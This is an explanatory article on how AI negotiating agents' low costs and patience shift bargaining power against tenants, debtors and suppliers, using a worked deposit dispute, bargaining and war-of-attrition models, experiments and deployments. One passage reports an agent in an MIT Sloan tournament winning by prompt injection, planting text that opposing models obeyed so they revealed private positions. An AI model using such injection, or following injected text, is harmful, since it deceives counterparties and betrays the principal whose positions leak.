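# Resource asymmetry between AI agents and people in bargaining

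## The parties, their resources and the basic terms

Resource asymmetry in bargaining is a difference in how much each party can spend on the negotiation, how long each can wait, and how much a failure to agree would hurt each of them. Landlords, insurers and lenders have long had the advantage over the individuals they deal with. Until recently, though, a company negotiated through employees and paid for every hour of their time. That gave individuals some protection, since few companies would keep a clerk on a $200 disagreement for three months. AI agents, which are systems that can hold a conversation, make proposals and conclude a deal without an employee, remove most of that cost. Nearly all of them run on large language models.

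Handling a small dispute now costs the company very little, but it costs the individual as much as it always did. This doesn't guarantee that the company gets whatever it asks for, because the value of a resource depends on the kind of contest. A party that can wait for years gains little from its patience if the other side can get the same thing elsewhere tomorrow, and a huge budget doesn't help in a negotiation that nobody can prolong. Describing these differences exactly requires a few terms and a numerical example.

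### A dispute over a deposit

Suppose a tenant has moved out of an apartment and disagrees with the property company about a $1,200 deposit. The company wants to keep it for cleaning and repainting; the tenant wants it back. A third party holds the money and will pay it out once the two agree on a split, so neither has the use of it in the meantime. The tenant handles the dispute herself, in hours she would otherwise spend on paid work. The company has given it to an AI agent. (The case is invented, figures included.)

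| | Tenant | Company, through its agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Savings | $500 | no practical limit |
| Cost of one more week | $40 of time | $1 |
| Most it can spend on the dispute | $400 | no practical limit |
| Weekly discount factor | 0.99 | 0.999 |

At $40 a week, the tenant's $400 lasts ten weeks. The same ten weeks cost the company $10.

The weekly cost and the discount factor describe two different effects of delay. The weekly cost is a *delay cost*, which is what one more period without agreement takes from a party in money, time or worry. The tenant bears it every week, whatever she gets in the end. A *discount factor* is the fraction of its value that a payment keeps if it arrives one period later, so a higher number means more patience. Discounting takes no money out of pocket, but it lowers the value of a later payment. At 0.99 a week, $1,200 that arrives in a year is worth about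 $712 to the tenant today, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 52 times is about 0.59. To the company, at 0.999, it is worth about $1,139. The tenant's figure implies more impatience than a typical credit card rate would, which is unsurprising for someone with $500 in the bank. If each side expected to win the whole deposit, one more week would cost the tenant $52 ($40 of time and $12 of lost value) and the company $2.20.

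The company in this case is the *principal*, the party whose money is at stake. The *agent* is the AI system that negotiates on its behalf. The tenant is the *counterparty*, the party on the other side. The agent and principal are easy to confuse because the counterparty may only ever meet the agent, but the principal can suddenly withdraw an offer the agent has made. In June 2026 a car dealer's chatbot made a buy-back offer, and the dealer revoked it for being too good, according to *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026).

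A party's *reservation value* is the worst deal it would still accept. With an AI agent, the principal normally sets this in advance. Pactum, whose software negotiates with suppliers for large buyers, gives an example in *Capture savings your team could never reach*. The agent asks a supplier for a 2% year-end discount, the supplier offers 1.5%, and the agent accepts because 1.5% is within the range the buyer chose. The buyer's reservation value was the bottom of that range, not the 2% the agent first asked for, and the supplier had no obvious way to learn it.

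Reservation values depend heavily on the *outside option*, which is what a party can get elsewhere by leaving the negotiation. For the tenant, that might be what she could expect to win in small-claims court, minus the filing fee and the burden of waiting. If that came to $700, she would have no reason to settle for $600. The *surplus* is the total gain from reaching an agreement. If a seller would accept as little as $8,000 for a car and a buyer would pay up to $9,000, the surplus is $1,000, and they bargain over how to divide it. In the deposit case, the whole $1,200 is surplus if neither side has an outside option. A cheap, quick court would shrink the surplus, because each side could then get something without the other's consent.

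An *offer* is a proposal of terms that the counterparty may accept or refuse, and refusing leaves her where she was. A *threat* is a statement that refusing will leave her worse off than she was. "We will return $500 today" is an offer. "If you don't take $500, we will bill you for the floors as well" contains both an offer and a threat. The distinction is not always clear, because an offer with a deadline may feel like a threat to a person who is running out of money, even when the company has done nothing to make refusing worse for her.

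### What the stronger side has more of

The term "resources" covers several different things. Some belong to the principal. Others come with the software, and anyone can buy those, including the tenant.

The principal supplies the money, which pays for lawyers, filing fees and a surveyor's report. The amount available sets the *budget limit*, the most a party can spend on a dispute before it has to stop. An agent with no funds behind it can draft a convincing letter about litigation, but it cannot pay for the litigation.

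The ability to absorb a failed deal also belongs to the principal, and it differs from having money to spend on the dispute. If the talks fail and the company gets nothing, the loss is negligible for a firm with thousands of apartments. A tenant who gets nothing loses more than twice her savings. She may sensibly prefer a certain $500 to an even chance of the full $1,200, although the gamble is worth $600 on average, while the company can decide by the average.

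Because an AI agent is software, sending one more message or negotiating for one more week costs almost nothing. Nutun, a South African company that buys and collects debts, uses an agent called Zoey to phone debtors, check their identity, and negotiate and conclude payment arrangements with no human on the line. *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month* (Cline, 2026) reported that the agent made more than 1.8 million calls in one month of 2026 and collected almost 7 million rand. That is under four rand a call, which would hardly cover a human caller's time. The agent was working on just over 80,000 accounts, so each got around 22 calls that month if the calls were spread evenly. Such low costs also make it easy to ask again after a refusal. Pactum advertises that a buyer can, "in one click", relaunch its approach to suppliers who declined.

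The software also lets a principal negotiate many cases at once, but only some principals can use this. During a half-hour presentation of Zoey, the system logged about 15 hours of live conversation, an average of about thirty conversations at once. Pactum offers thousands at once. This capacity is very useful to a *repeat player*, a party that has many similar disputes and can spread costs and reputation across them. A property company can write its instructions once and use them with every departing tenant, while a tenant with only one deposit at stake gains nothing from running many copies of an agent.

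A more capable and more expensive model is partly the agent's resource and partly the principal's, because the ability is in the software but the principal's money decides who gets it. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of an experiment by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, a buyer who uses a weak agent against a strong selling agent loses about 2%. The models in that experiment are now well out of date.

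Who owns the agent matters because people have started to get agents of their own. Grok Bot calls businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers, who remain legally responsible for the calls, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). InsuranceNewsNet's *Could AI claims settlement without a lawyer become the new norm?* describes an agent built by the company Mighty that tells accident victims what their claim is worth and then approaches the auto insurer. If a similar agent took over the tenant's phone calls, her $40 a week might fall to a few dollars, and her budget would then last more than ten weeks. The agent wouldn't change her discount factor of 0.99 or her $500 in savings, so she still couldn't do without the $1,200.

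A resource advantage is also distinct from an advantage in information or skill, although a company with one tends to have the others. A party has an information advantage when it knows more than the other side, especially about the other side's reservation value. Grocery prices are an example, although shoppers don't haggle over them. In late 2025, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers shop for the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one Washington supermarket, shoppers were shown four different prices for a dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79. As Manchon (2026) notes in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, only the seller could see all the prices. Instacart said that it showed prices at random and did not base them on personal data. It dropped the tests less than two weeks after the findings were published. Zoey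 goes further, using years of collections data to predict how likely a customer is to pay and how much the customer can afford. The second prediction is close to an estimate of the counterparty's budget limit.

Skill is how well a party uses what it has. Researchers at MIT Sloan ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and the overall winner prepared methodically before each one, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Another agent did well by prompt injection, planting text in its messages that the opposing model followed as an instruction. This skill gave it an information advantage, because its opponents revealed their private positions.

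One way to tell the three apart is to imagine that both sides know everything and make no mistakes. The information and skill advantages would disappear, but the resource advantage would remain. A tenant who had read every figure in the table and bargained perfectly would still have ten weeks.

### Where companies' agents already negotiate

Procurement is the most developed use. PYMNTS names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone among the companies whose agents negotiate with suppliers at scale, and the terms are binding. Pactum counts more than 50,000 supplier negotiations for over 50 enterprises. The suppliers include small firms, and buyers use agents with them because they are small. According to a heavily promotional interview in Procurement Magazine (2026), buyers had never negotiated with the vast majority of their suppliers because they did not have the staff.

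The stakes can now be small. Pactum reports winning a little over $21 million in discounts, or roughly $420 per negotiation, which is about a third of the disputed deposit. That average is rough because many of the negotiations aimed at later payment instead of a lower price. Where suppliers did agree to wait longer, the median extension was 30 days. The delay gives a large buyer free cash but is a real loss to a small supplier with a low discount factor, even though the invoice price hasn't changed. Pactum, which sells the software, also says that 82% of suppliers in a Walmart campaign preferred its agent to a human, but this is better evidence of convenience than of good terms. A supplier can like the absence of delays and still have conceded more than it would have if a busy buyer had never called.

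Companies now use AI agents to bargain with customers who are thinking of leaving. Sierra, which sells such agents, describes an entertainment business whose agent takes calls from subscribers who want to cancel, listens to their complaints and makes them offers. It also describes an insurer whose agent looks for signs that a customer is about to cancel and makes an offer before the decision is final. These negotiations are over a few dollars a month, and the main burden on the customer is the time the conversation takes. To limit that time, California will require businesses, from January 1, 2027, to try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or else call back, as PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports.

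Debt collection puts AI agents opposite people with little money to spare. In Brazil, the fintech company Fintalk says that AI conducts 93% of debt negotiations without a human attendant and cuts collection costs by up to 40% (Machado da Costa, 2026, *IA já conduz 93% das negociações de dívidas sem atendente humano*). Nutun, which serves British and American clients, was preparing to deploy its AI debt collector, Zoey, globally in November 2026, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *Nutun eyes global deployment of AI debt collector*. The head of its South African business told Cline that the company had changed Zoey's "harshness" some months earlier and got a better net result in parts of its portfolio and a worse response in others. The principal can therefore adjust the agent's tone for each campaign. Lenders have also begun to let AI arrange payments with borrowers who have fallen behind,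 within rules the lender sets, and staff review cases where the borrower still can't manage the terms. PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026) also reports that 45% of subprime consumers fell behind on their bills after a financial shock, which gives some idea of who these borrowers are.

The nearest real parallel to the deposit case is rent collection. Asset Living manages more than 450,000 apartments and other units in the United States and uses agents from a company called EliseAI for leasing, collections and messages to residents. The system sent over 130,000 personalized payment reminders in the second quarter of 2025, and the companies credit it with raising on-time payment by six percentage points, according to their *Asset Living Advances Operational Excellence with EliseAI Partnership*. Landlords have sent automatic reminders for years, but tenants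 can reply to EliseAI's agents to query a bill or ask to pay in installments, as Bisnow explained when the collections product was fairly new. According to EliseAI's *AI for Centralized Property Management*, the agent explains charges, sets up payment plans and brings in guarantors and co-signers, so a dispute with one tenant can reach a parent or a friend who signed the lease. At the housing company PeakMade, EliseAI reports, the agent handled over 85% of conversations about late rent and saved the staff 954 hours in a quarter, while tenants still spent their own time on those conversations.

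## How patience, wealth and alternatives set the terms

The tenant in the deposit case has less money and less patience than the company, and each hour spent bargaining costs the tenant more. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can measure each of these disadvantages in dollars. The calculations treat both sides as selfish, fully informed and incapable of mistakes. Real tenants aren't like that, and people in experiments follow the theory closely in some ways and depart from it in others.

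### Taking turns to make offers

The standard model of bargaining comes from the economist Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two parties have to divide a sum of money. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts, which ends the bargaining, or refuses and makes a counteroffer one period later. They can go on forever, and a refused offer no longer binds anyone.

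Suppose a period is a week and the tenant goes first. Let *x* be the share she gets when it is her turn to propose, and *y* the share the company gets when it is the company's turn. Because the rounds have no end, her position is the same each time her turn comes back, so *x* and *y* stay the same too. If the company refuses her offer, it can have *y* a week later, which is worth *d2* × *y* today, where *d2* is the company's discount factor. It would refuse anything less, and she has no reason to offer more. So she keeps

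*x* = 1 − *d2* × *y*

On the company's turn the same reasoning applies with the tenant's discount factor, *d1*:

*y* = 1 − *d1* × *x*

Putting the expression for *y* into the equation for *x* gives *x* = 1 − *d2* + *d1* × *d2* × *x*, and therefore

*x* = (1 − *d2*) / (1 − *d1* × *d2*)

With 0.99 for the tenant and 0.999 for the company, her share is 0.001 divided by 0.01099, or 9.1%, which gives her $109.19 of the $1,200. She offers the company the other $1,090.81, and it accepts at once because waiting a week for its own turn would let it keep $1,091.90, which is worth the same $1,090.81 to it now. If the company goes first, she gets $108.10. Rubinstein proved that no other outcome is possible as long as neither side believes a threat that the other wouldn't want to carry out.

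The company gets 91% of the money because it is more patient than the tenant, though neither side waits in this model. Both can work out what would happen if she refused, so they agree immediately. The split depends on their relative patience. She loses 1% of the value each week and the company loses 0.1%, so they divide the money at about ten to one in the company's favor. If both had a discount factor of 0.99, she would get $603 by going first. If the company's stayed at 0.999 and she raised hers to 0.995, perhaps by borrowing more cheaply, she would get $200.

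An AI agent's speed gives it very little advantage here. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the tenant's share settles at about $108.64, whether the company's agent replies in a second or in a day. Being slow can even help. *A Rubinstein bargaining experiment in continuous time* (Leng, 2023) tested a version of the model in which either side may propose at any moment but must then wait before making a new offer or accepting one. In theory, the side with the longer wait gets more.

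### When every round costs money

Rubinstein also solved a version in which money keeps its value but each side pays a fixed cost for every round without agreement. The side with the lower cost takes everything if it makes the first offer, and otherwise takes all but an amount equal to its own cost for one round. The tenant, who pays $40 a week while the company pays $1, gets $1 if the tenant makes the first offer and nothing if the company does.

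To see why, suppose she expected to get $600 the next time she proposed. A week before that, the company could offer her $560, since refusing would cost her $40, and keep $640 for itself. A week earlier, she would have to offer the company $639, since refusing would cost it $1, and would keep $561. Her share falls by another $39 with every two weeks we reason back, until the company can offer her nothing.

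Which side has the lower cost matters, but the size of the difference hardly does. If the company paid $39 a week, it would still take the whole deposit by going first. The result matters for an AI agent that costs almost nothing to run because running it will cost less than nearly anyone's time.

The company might even get more than the deposit. *The Bargaining Trap* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2021) showed that if the talks can end only in agreement, the side with the higher cost will pay to end them and can finish worse off than if it had never started. The tenant would give up her $1,200 and pay the company something more. Letting her walk away without a deal prevents this, but in theory it doesn't improve her terms any further, because she would leave with nothing.

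### Fear of ending up with nothing

A person may accept a poor offer out of impatience, or because the talks could collapse. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that takes the risk of collapse into account. Under this rule, the agreed deal is the one that gives the largest number when the two sides' gains, each measured against having no deal, are multiplied together. If both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff, the tenant and the company split the deposit at $600 each.

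The gains don't have to be in dollars. Someone with $500 in savings cares more about the first $500 of a settlement than about the next, and a common way to express this is logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. The tenant's gain from a settlement of *x* dollars is then ln((500 + *x*)/500), while the company's is still 1,200 − *x*. The product is largest where

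(1,200 − *x*) / (500 + *x*) = ln((500 + *x*)/500)

which gives $502.54 for the tenant and $697.46 for the company. Her fear of getting nothing has cost her about $97. With $5,000 in savings she would get $584, and with $100 only $399.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects multiplying the gains, which may look arbitrary, to the exchange of offers. In one of its models, the parties don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a small risk that the talks break down for good. As that risk approaches zero, the outcome gets closer to Nash's solution. Because any refusal could end the talks, the party that would be hurt more by losing the deal has to concede more.

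The same risk can also help the tenant, because it makes the company's patience less useful. Suppose that each week there is a 1% chance that something outside both parties' control ends the talks and leaves them with nothing. This multiplies both discount factors by 0.99, and if the tenant is risk-neutral, her share when she goes first rises from $109 to $430. If the weekly chance is 5%, her share is $569. The company's patience helps it most when nothing can interrupt the dispute, such as when a third party will hold the disputed money forever.

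A bargainer's fear of risk helps the other side in the standard result, which *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (2002) calls well known, but this doesn't hold in every model. According to *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game*, risk aversion can raise a bargainer's payoff when offers alternate and both sides discount the future, even with full information. Osborne found another exception in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, where a person may want to appear more afraid of risk than they are. The $97 is therefore less secure than the figures for patience, since it depends on how the talks could end.

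### An alternative counts only if it is better than the deal

The seller in the earlier car example would accept $8,000, and the buyer would pay up to $9,000. If they are equally patient, they settle at about $8,500. Now suppose a dealer offers the seller $8,300. The seller then has less to lose, but that does not necessarily raise the price. Economists often calculated as if it did, treating $8,300 as the seller's new starting point and splitting the remaining $700 evenly, for a price of $8,650.

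Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued that the price should stay at $8,500. The buyer knows the seller won't leave a negotiation heading for $8,500 to take $8,300, so a threat to leave is empty. If the dealer offers $8,700, the threat is real and the buyer has to match the offer, but has no reason to pay more. This is the outside-option principle. The older method gives $8,850 in that case. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions, and the outside-option principle did well against the older method.

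Under this principle, a court claim helps people more when their bargaining position is weak. A patient tenant who could expect $600 from bargaining gains nothing from a claim worth $400 to her. For the impatient tenant, the same claim raises the settlement from $109 to $400. The claim worth $700 would get her a $700 settlement. The company would agree to that if, for example, the court was likely to award her $800 and she would lose $100 of it to the fee and the wait, because settling would leave the company with $500 instead of $400. However, a claim in a slow court is worth much less to an impatient person.

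Two details can change the result. The first is whether anybody has to choose the alternative. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) distinguishes an option that a party can leave to take from a payoff that both sides receive if an outside event ends the talks. If such an event is possible, even a poor fallback improves a party's terms, because the party loses less if the talks break down. The second is when a party can leave. The principle holds when a party can leave only after refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to keep it from leaving. Shaked studied markets where people make deals quickly over the telephone and a party can hang up as soon as the other side refuses. Several outcomes are then possible, and in some of them saying "this is my final offer" works. Companies' agents already do much of their bargaining by phone.

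*How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) reports that people make less use of a good fallback than they should. In its experiment, 176 students in Aberdeen earned their fallbacks by turning strings of letters into numbers, at 15 pence a string, and then bargained in pairs over £10. If a pair failed to agree, each student kept their fallback for that round. In theory, an extra £1 of fallback should add 50 pence to a student's payoff and take the same amount from the other's. In an earlier experiment by the same economists, with fallbacks of 5% to 45% of the total, the effects in free bargaining were only about 60% of that size.

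The students came close to using their full advantage only when they could exchange offers freely for two minutes and one of them had a fallback worth more than half the money. An equal split would then have given that student less than the fallback. With smaller fallbacks, many pairs still split the money almost equally. A court claim worth $700 might therefore help the tenant more reliably than one worth $500, even though in theory she would collect the full value of either.

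### Whether a large budget wins by itself

In these models, wealth alone doesn't win a negotiation, though many people assume it does. Rubinstein's formula depends on each side's discount factor, not on how much money it has. If the company had a billion dollars but lost 1% a week by waiting, as the tenant does, the two would split the deposit almost evenly.

Wealth affects the terms indirectly. A rich party seldom has to borrow while it waits, so it is more patient. It can absorb the loss of a failed deal, so it doesn't make concessions out of fear. It can also pay for better alternatives, such as a lawyer or keeping an apartment empty until a better tenant appears. These effects differ greatly in size. Compared with an even split of $600, the tenant's fear of loss cost her $97 and her impatience cost her $491.

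Her $400 budget limit has no effect, because in these models the parties agree before anyone has spent anything. That changes if each side has to pay to stay in the talks and can't see whether the other has paid. *Costly Bargaining as a War of Attrition* (Karagözoğlu and Rachmilevitch, 2018) showed that when the costs of delay are small, two sides that follow the same strategy simply try to outlast each other.

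Having to pay for employees' time used to offset some of the advantage a rich party gets from its patience. This offset is easy to calculate if both sides have a weekly expense and discount future gains, and the tenant can walk away with nothing. The tenant's figures stay the same.

| Company's cost per week | What the tenant gets if she goes first |
| --- | --- |
| $1 | $2.20 |
| $30 | $31.20 |
| $42 | $295 |
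| $45 | $568 |
| $52 or more | $1,200 |

When a clerk's time costs the company $45 a week, that cost almost exactly offsets the advantage the company gets from its patience. If an agent replaces the clerk at $1 a week, the tenant loses $566. But nearly all of that change happens while the weekly cost is between $52 and $39. A company whose clerks already handled such disputes for $30 a week would gain only $29 by switching to an agent. So agents should make the most difference in disputes that used to cost the company more than the individual, typically because they required skilled staff or hours on the phone. If the company still needs a person to approve settlements or take over difficult calls, the cost of that person's time still offsets part of its advantage.

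An agent of her own would help the tenant, but only to a limited extent. If it cut her weekly cost to $1 as well, she would get $109, because the two costs would cancel out and give the same result as the patience model. At $3 a week she would still get $2.20. Real settlements probably don't depend so much on a difference of $2 a week.

### What people do in the laboratory

When volunteers play these games for money, they mostly ignore differences in discounting but exploit differences in cost. Zwick and Mak review the experiments in *Gaming with Fairness*. In one, pairs divided 60 Israeli shekels that lost value with every refusal. If the person who went first kept 90% of the value after each refusal and the other kept 50%, theory predicted that the first person would get 91% of the money. With the rates reversed, it predicted 18%. The volunteers came nowhere near these figures, and the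 impatient openers received the better final offers on average. Equal payoffs explained the results better than the theory did.

*Effects of fixed costs in two-person sequential bargaining* (Rapoport, Weg and Felsenthal, 1990) used a similar design with 30 shekels, but charged one player 0.1 shekels a round and the other 2.5. Many of the low-cost players demanded nearly everything, and with experience they generally got what the theory predicts. Zwick and Mak think the results differ because, when the money shrinks, a weak player who keeps refusing brings both sides closer to zero, and so closer to equality, whereas with fixed costs every refusal leaves the weak player further behind.

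This isn't reassuring for the tenant, because another week of bargaining mostly takes up her own time. That is a fixed cost of the kind that low-cost players exploited, and an AI agent reduces the same kind of cost for the company.

In an experiment by Eythan Weg and Rami Zwick, a right to quit protected the weaker side much better than theory suggests. Pairs divided $20, and a refusal cost one player $2.00 and the other $0.10. The low-cost player went first. When nobody could quit, by the third game in which the opener played that role, 59% of games ended with the low-cost player getting at least 80% of the money. When either player could end the game with nothing for both, no games gave the low-cost player that much. Players quit in only 4 of 108 games, but the possibility was enough to make the stronger players ask for less. The tenant can also stop replying, but a company with thousands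 of apartments may mind losing one deposit much less than a student minds losing $20.

The size of the costs also mattered, which makes the sudden jump in the table less plausible as a description of people. In *What Price Fairness?*, Zwick and Chen had pairs divide 50 Hong Kong dollars. The low-cost player paid between $0.50 and $5 for a refusal, and the high-cost player paid between $10 and $14.50. Strong players stuck to extreme demands more firmly when a refusal cost them less, and weak players stopped resisting sooner when it cost them more. If companies behave like these players, a company that replaces a $45 clerk with a $1 agent should make tougher demands, and so should one that replaces a $30 clerk.

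Experience made the high-cost players give in more, while the low-cost players didn't lower their demands. A tenant bargaining over one deposit hasn't had that experience, and her stubbornness may protect her. A debtor who hears from the same agent twenty times a month could well learn to give in.

In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) made people actually wait for their money, because shrinking the sum on a screen imitates waiting poorly. Pairs bargained in a single session, but each refusal postponed one person's payment by a week and the other's by a month. Those who faced the shorter delay got better terms, which is the first direct evidence that patience gives people bargaining power. The effect was small. About half of all opening proposals were equal splits, and the average advantage stayed below 3.5% of the money, which would be $42 of the deposit. The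 advantage was no longer statistically significant when everyone had to wait an extra week before any payment could arrive, which suggests that it comes mainly from one side's wish to have money today. Students in a laboratory may feel that wish less strongly than someone with $500 in the bank and rent due.

People also agree more slowly than theory predicts. Perfectly informed players should accept the first offer, but in the experiment in *Power Asymmetry and Escalation in Bargaining* (Vollstädt, 2011), unequal power led to more repeated refusals, and asking people to consider the other side's perspective didn't reduce them.

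## Attrition: winning by outlasting the other side

In Rubinstein's model the tenant and the company settle at once, because both can see what waiting would bring. Many real disputes last longer. The tenant asks for her $1,200, the company refuses, and they repeat themselves until one of them stops writing. This is a *war of attrition*, a contest in which both sides lose something for every period they stay and the last to quit wins the prize. Most models of it favor an AI agent that costs $1 a week, but the simplest one puts that agent at a disadvantage.

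### A contest that ends when someone quits

The biologist John Maynard Smith developed the model in the early 1970s to explain how animals settle conflicts by display instead of fighting. Each animal loses time and energy while the display lasts, and the one that leaves first gets nothing. Economists have since applied the model to strikes, price wars and lawsuits.

In the deposit case, suppose both sides insist on the full $1,200 and either can quit at any moment and get nothing. Each week the dispute lasts costs the tenant $40 and the company $1. We leave out her $400 budget limit for now. Discount factors don't matter in this version either, since quitting with nothing is worth the same now or later.

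If the tenant knew when the company would quit, she would either wait for that day or leave immediately. So if both are to stay for a while, neither can be predictable, and each has to be indifferent between quitting now and staying a little longer. Let *q* be the company's chance of quitting in a given week. One more week costs the tenant $40 and wins her $1,200 with probability *q*, so she is indifferent when

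40 = *q* × 1,200

which makes *q* 1/30, or 3.3% a week. For the company, one more week costs $1, so the tenant's weekly chance of quitting has to be 1/1,200, or 0.083%. Each side quits at a rate equal to the other side's delay cost divided by the other side's prize, as Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, derives more formally.

This result is odd because the tenant wins 40 times out of 41, even though waiting costs the company a fortieth as much as it costs her. She wins so often because the company quits forty times as readily. The contest lasts 29 weeks on average and costs her $1,171, which is exactly what her chance of winning is worth, so on average neither she nor the company gains anything. Together they spend an average of $1,200, the full amount in dispute. Using a cheaper agent even lowers the company's chance of winning, from 53% with a clerk at $45 a week to 2.4% with an agent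 at $1 a week.

This prediction follows because each side's rate of quitting depends only on what keeps the *other* side willing to stay. Waiting is very hard on the tenant, so she stays only if the company is fairly likely to give in soon. In *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, Gieczewski (2023) calls the prediction implausible when the two sides differ, and few economists would defend it as a forecast of who wins.

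### Why the side with lower costs usually wins

The same contest has two other equilibria, one where the tenant quits immediately and one where the company does. In each, the side that quits is sure the other never will. The basic model doesn't rule out any of the three equilibria, so it doesn't predict who wins. Adding a little doubt about the opponent is enough to produce a prediction.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the tenant would never quit, perhaps out of anger, and a 1% chance that the company has given its agent no authority to concede. Levin's notes solve this version. If ordinary companies quit at a rate of 1/30 a week, all of them will have quit after 138 weeks, and a tenant who is still waiting then knows that her opponent will never give in. Because tenants quit at a much slower rate, the company would need 5,526 weeks, about 106 years, to learn the same about her. But both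 sides must reach this certainty at the same time, because an ordinary tenant or company would quit once it knew the other side never would. That is possible only if the tenant is very likely to quit at the start, and with these figures the probability that she does is 98.9%.

A clerk at $45 a week would reverse this, and the company would give in immediately 40% of the time. Switching to an agent now has the expected effect, and it is very large. For the tenant to start level with a $1 agent, the company would have to believe there was an 89% chance that she was someone who never quits. A company with many disputes can also build a reputation for never conceding, which a tenant with only one dispute can't do.

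Levin's stubborn players are those who gain by continuing. An ordinary company can be one if it holds the disputed money. At a weekly discount factor of 0.999, the use of $1,200 is worth $1.20 a week to the company. It would lose money by waiting if a clerk handled the dispute at $45 a week, but with an agent at $1 a week it makes 20 cents a week for as long as the dispute lasts. It then has no financial reason to end the dispute. An insurer with an unpaid claim is in a similar position.

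*A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) analyzes contests in which players earn money while they wait. In its model the delay still ends, because earning the money gradually uses up something the player needs, such as a stock of goods, and the last to move suffers a penalty. A landlord's bank balance doesn't run down that way. The penalty would have to come from the law, such as a rule that a landlord who wrongly keeps a deposit must repay double.

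The tenant's determination may not help her if the company can't see it. *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) models a contest in which each side knows how much the prize is worth to itself but only the range of what it might be worth to the other. Myatt adds a small complication, such as a distant time limit after which chance decides the winner, so that the model has only one outcome. The side that looks weaker beforehand then quits almost at once, even if it actually values the prize more. A tenant who badly needs the $1,200 would do no better than a typical tenant unless she could show the company how far she would go. This near-instant exit occurs only when the complication is tiny and the two sides look clearly different. Otherwise, the weaker-looking side quits quickly but not instantly, or both sides fight for a while.

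Many disputes drag on, though, even if the weaker side should give up at once. Gieczewski explains this by letting the costs of fighting change over time. The tenant may find a free legal clinic, or the company may get bad publicity. As long as conditions don't favor either side too strongly, both stay in, hoping conditions will shift in their favor. If conditions hardly change, the stronger side wins immediately, as in the other models.

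He also finds that giving up part of the prize is never worthwhile when the dispute is purely about money, but can be when the two sides value different things. For example, the company might lose nothing by giving the tenant a good reference for her next landlord, and she might then have much less to gain by continuing the dispute.

*Continuing Wars of Attrition* (Agastya and McAfee, 2006) offers another explanation for why weak players fight on. It models a war as a tug of war with many battles. The side that puts more effort into a battle wins it and moves one step closer to final victory. The side that loses the war ends up worse off than if the war had never been decided. A weak player therefore has a reason to fight the early battles, since a later defeat hurts less. The war can also end in a draw, where neither side finds further effort worthwhile.

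This fits a debtor better than the tenant, because a debtor keeps the money while the dispute continues and she gets nothing. To a debtor as impatient as she is, a debt due in a year matters far less than one due today, so the impatience that ruined her bargaining position makes delay attractive to a debtor. Collectors used to stop pursuing many small debts because their time cost more than the debts were worth. An agent that makes calls as cheaply as Nutun's has little reason to stop.

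### When one side will run out of money

The tenant can last ten weeks. If the company knows this, she should give up before the first one.

The argument works backward from week ten, after which she has to quit. At the start of that week, the company can win $1,200 by paying $1 more, so it will certainly stay. Her tenth $40 would therefore be wasted, and she should quit after week nine. But then the company will certainly stay through week nine, so her ninth payment would be wasted too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, so she should never make a payment at all. Her budget limit made no difference in the bargaining models, but here it costs her the whole deposit, even though she spends none of her budget.

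The side that can last longer wins, however small the gap. A company that could keep going for eleven weeks would beat her just as surely as one that could keep going for a thousand. The side that lasts longer is not always the richer one. If the property company's managers allowed no more than $400 for any one dispute, a clerk at $45 a week would use that up in less than nine weeks, and the company would give in first. An agent could continue for almost eight years on the same $400.

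Usually neither side knows the other's limit. *Resource inequality in the war of attrition* (Huangfu, Ghosh and Liu, 2023) models this case and finds that the side with more resources always fights, while the side with fewer sometimes gives up and sometimes fights until its money is gone, to appear richer than it is. The outcome is often more unequal than it would be if both limits were known. A wider gap in resources can make the contest longer or shorter.

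In their simplest case, each side has either a small budget or a large one, and the company would outlast the tenant if both were large. Suppose the small budget lasts ten weeks. The $1,200 is worth thirty weeks of the tenant's time, so her tipping point is *e* to the power of −10/30, or about 72%. If she thinks it more than 72% likely that the company has the large budget, she should give up at once, even if she has a large one herself. Anyone who rents from a firm with thousands of apartments would probably put the chance higher than that.

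A bluff also depends on the other side not knowing how long the bluffer can hold out. Unions that advertise their strike funds before wage talks are trying to look as if they can outlast the employer, and a tenant could do something similar by mentioning a lawyer. But she would find it hard to pass as rich if the agent can estimate what she can afford, as Nutun's does with debtors.

### Denied insurance claims

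A company can exhaust someone without planning to if each step takes more from the individual than from the company. An agent can request another document in a second, and the tenant may need an evening to provide it. Waiting on hold uses up a caller's time at almost no expense to the company. If such demands raised the tenant's costs from $40 to $80 a week, her money would last five weeks instead of ten.

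Repeated refusals work the same way, and they can happen without any bad intention. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, gives the example of an insurer that rejects a claim because of a misspelled name, then rejects the corrected claim because the plan doesn't cover the service. Insurers may record the reasons one after another, so a patient can fix one problem only to learn about the next.

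The best data on how often people give up come from American health insurance. One set of KFF figures covers plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts requests for approval before treatment in the private plans that serve more than half of the people on Medicare.

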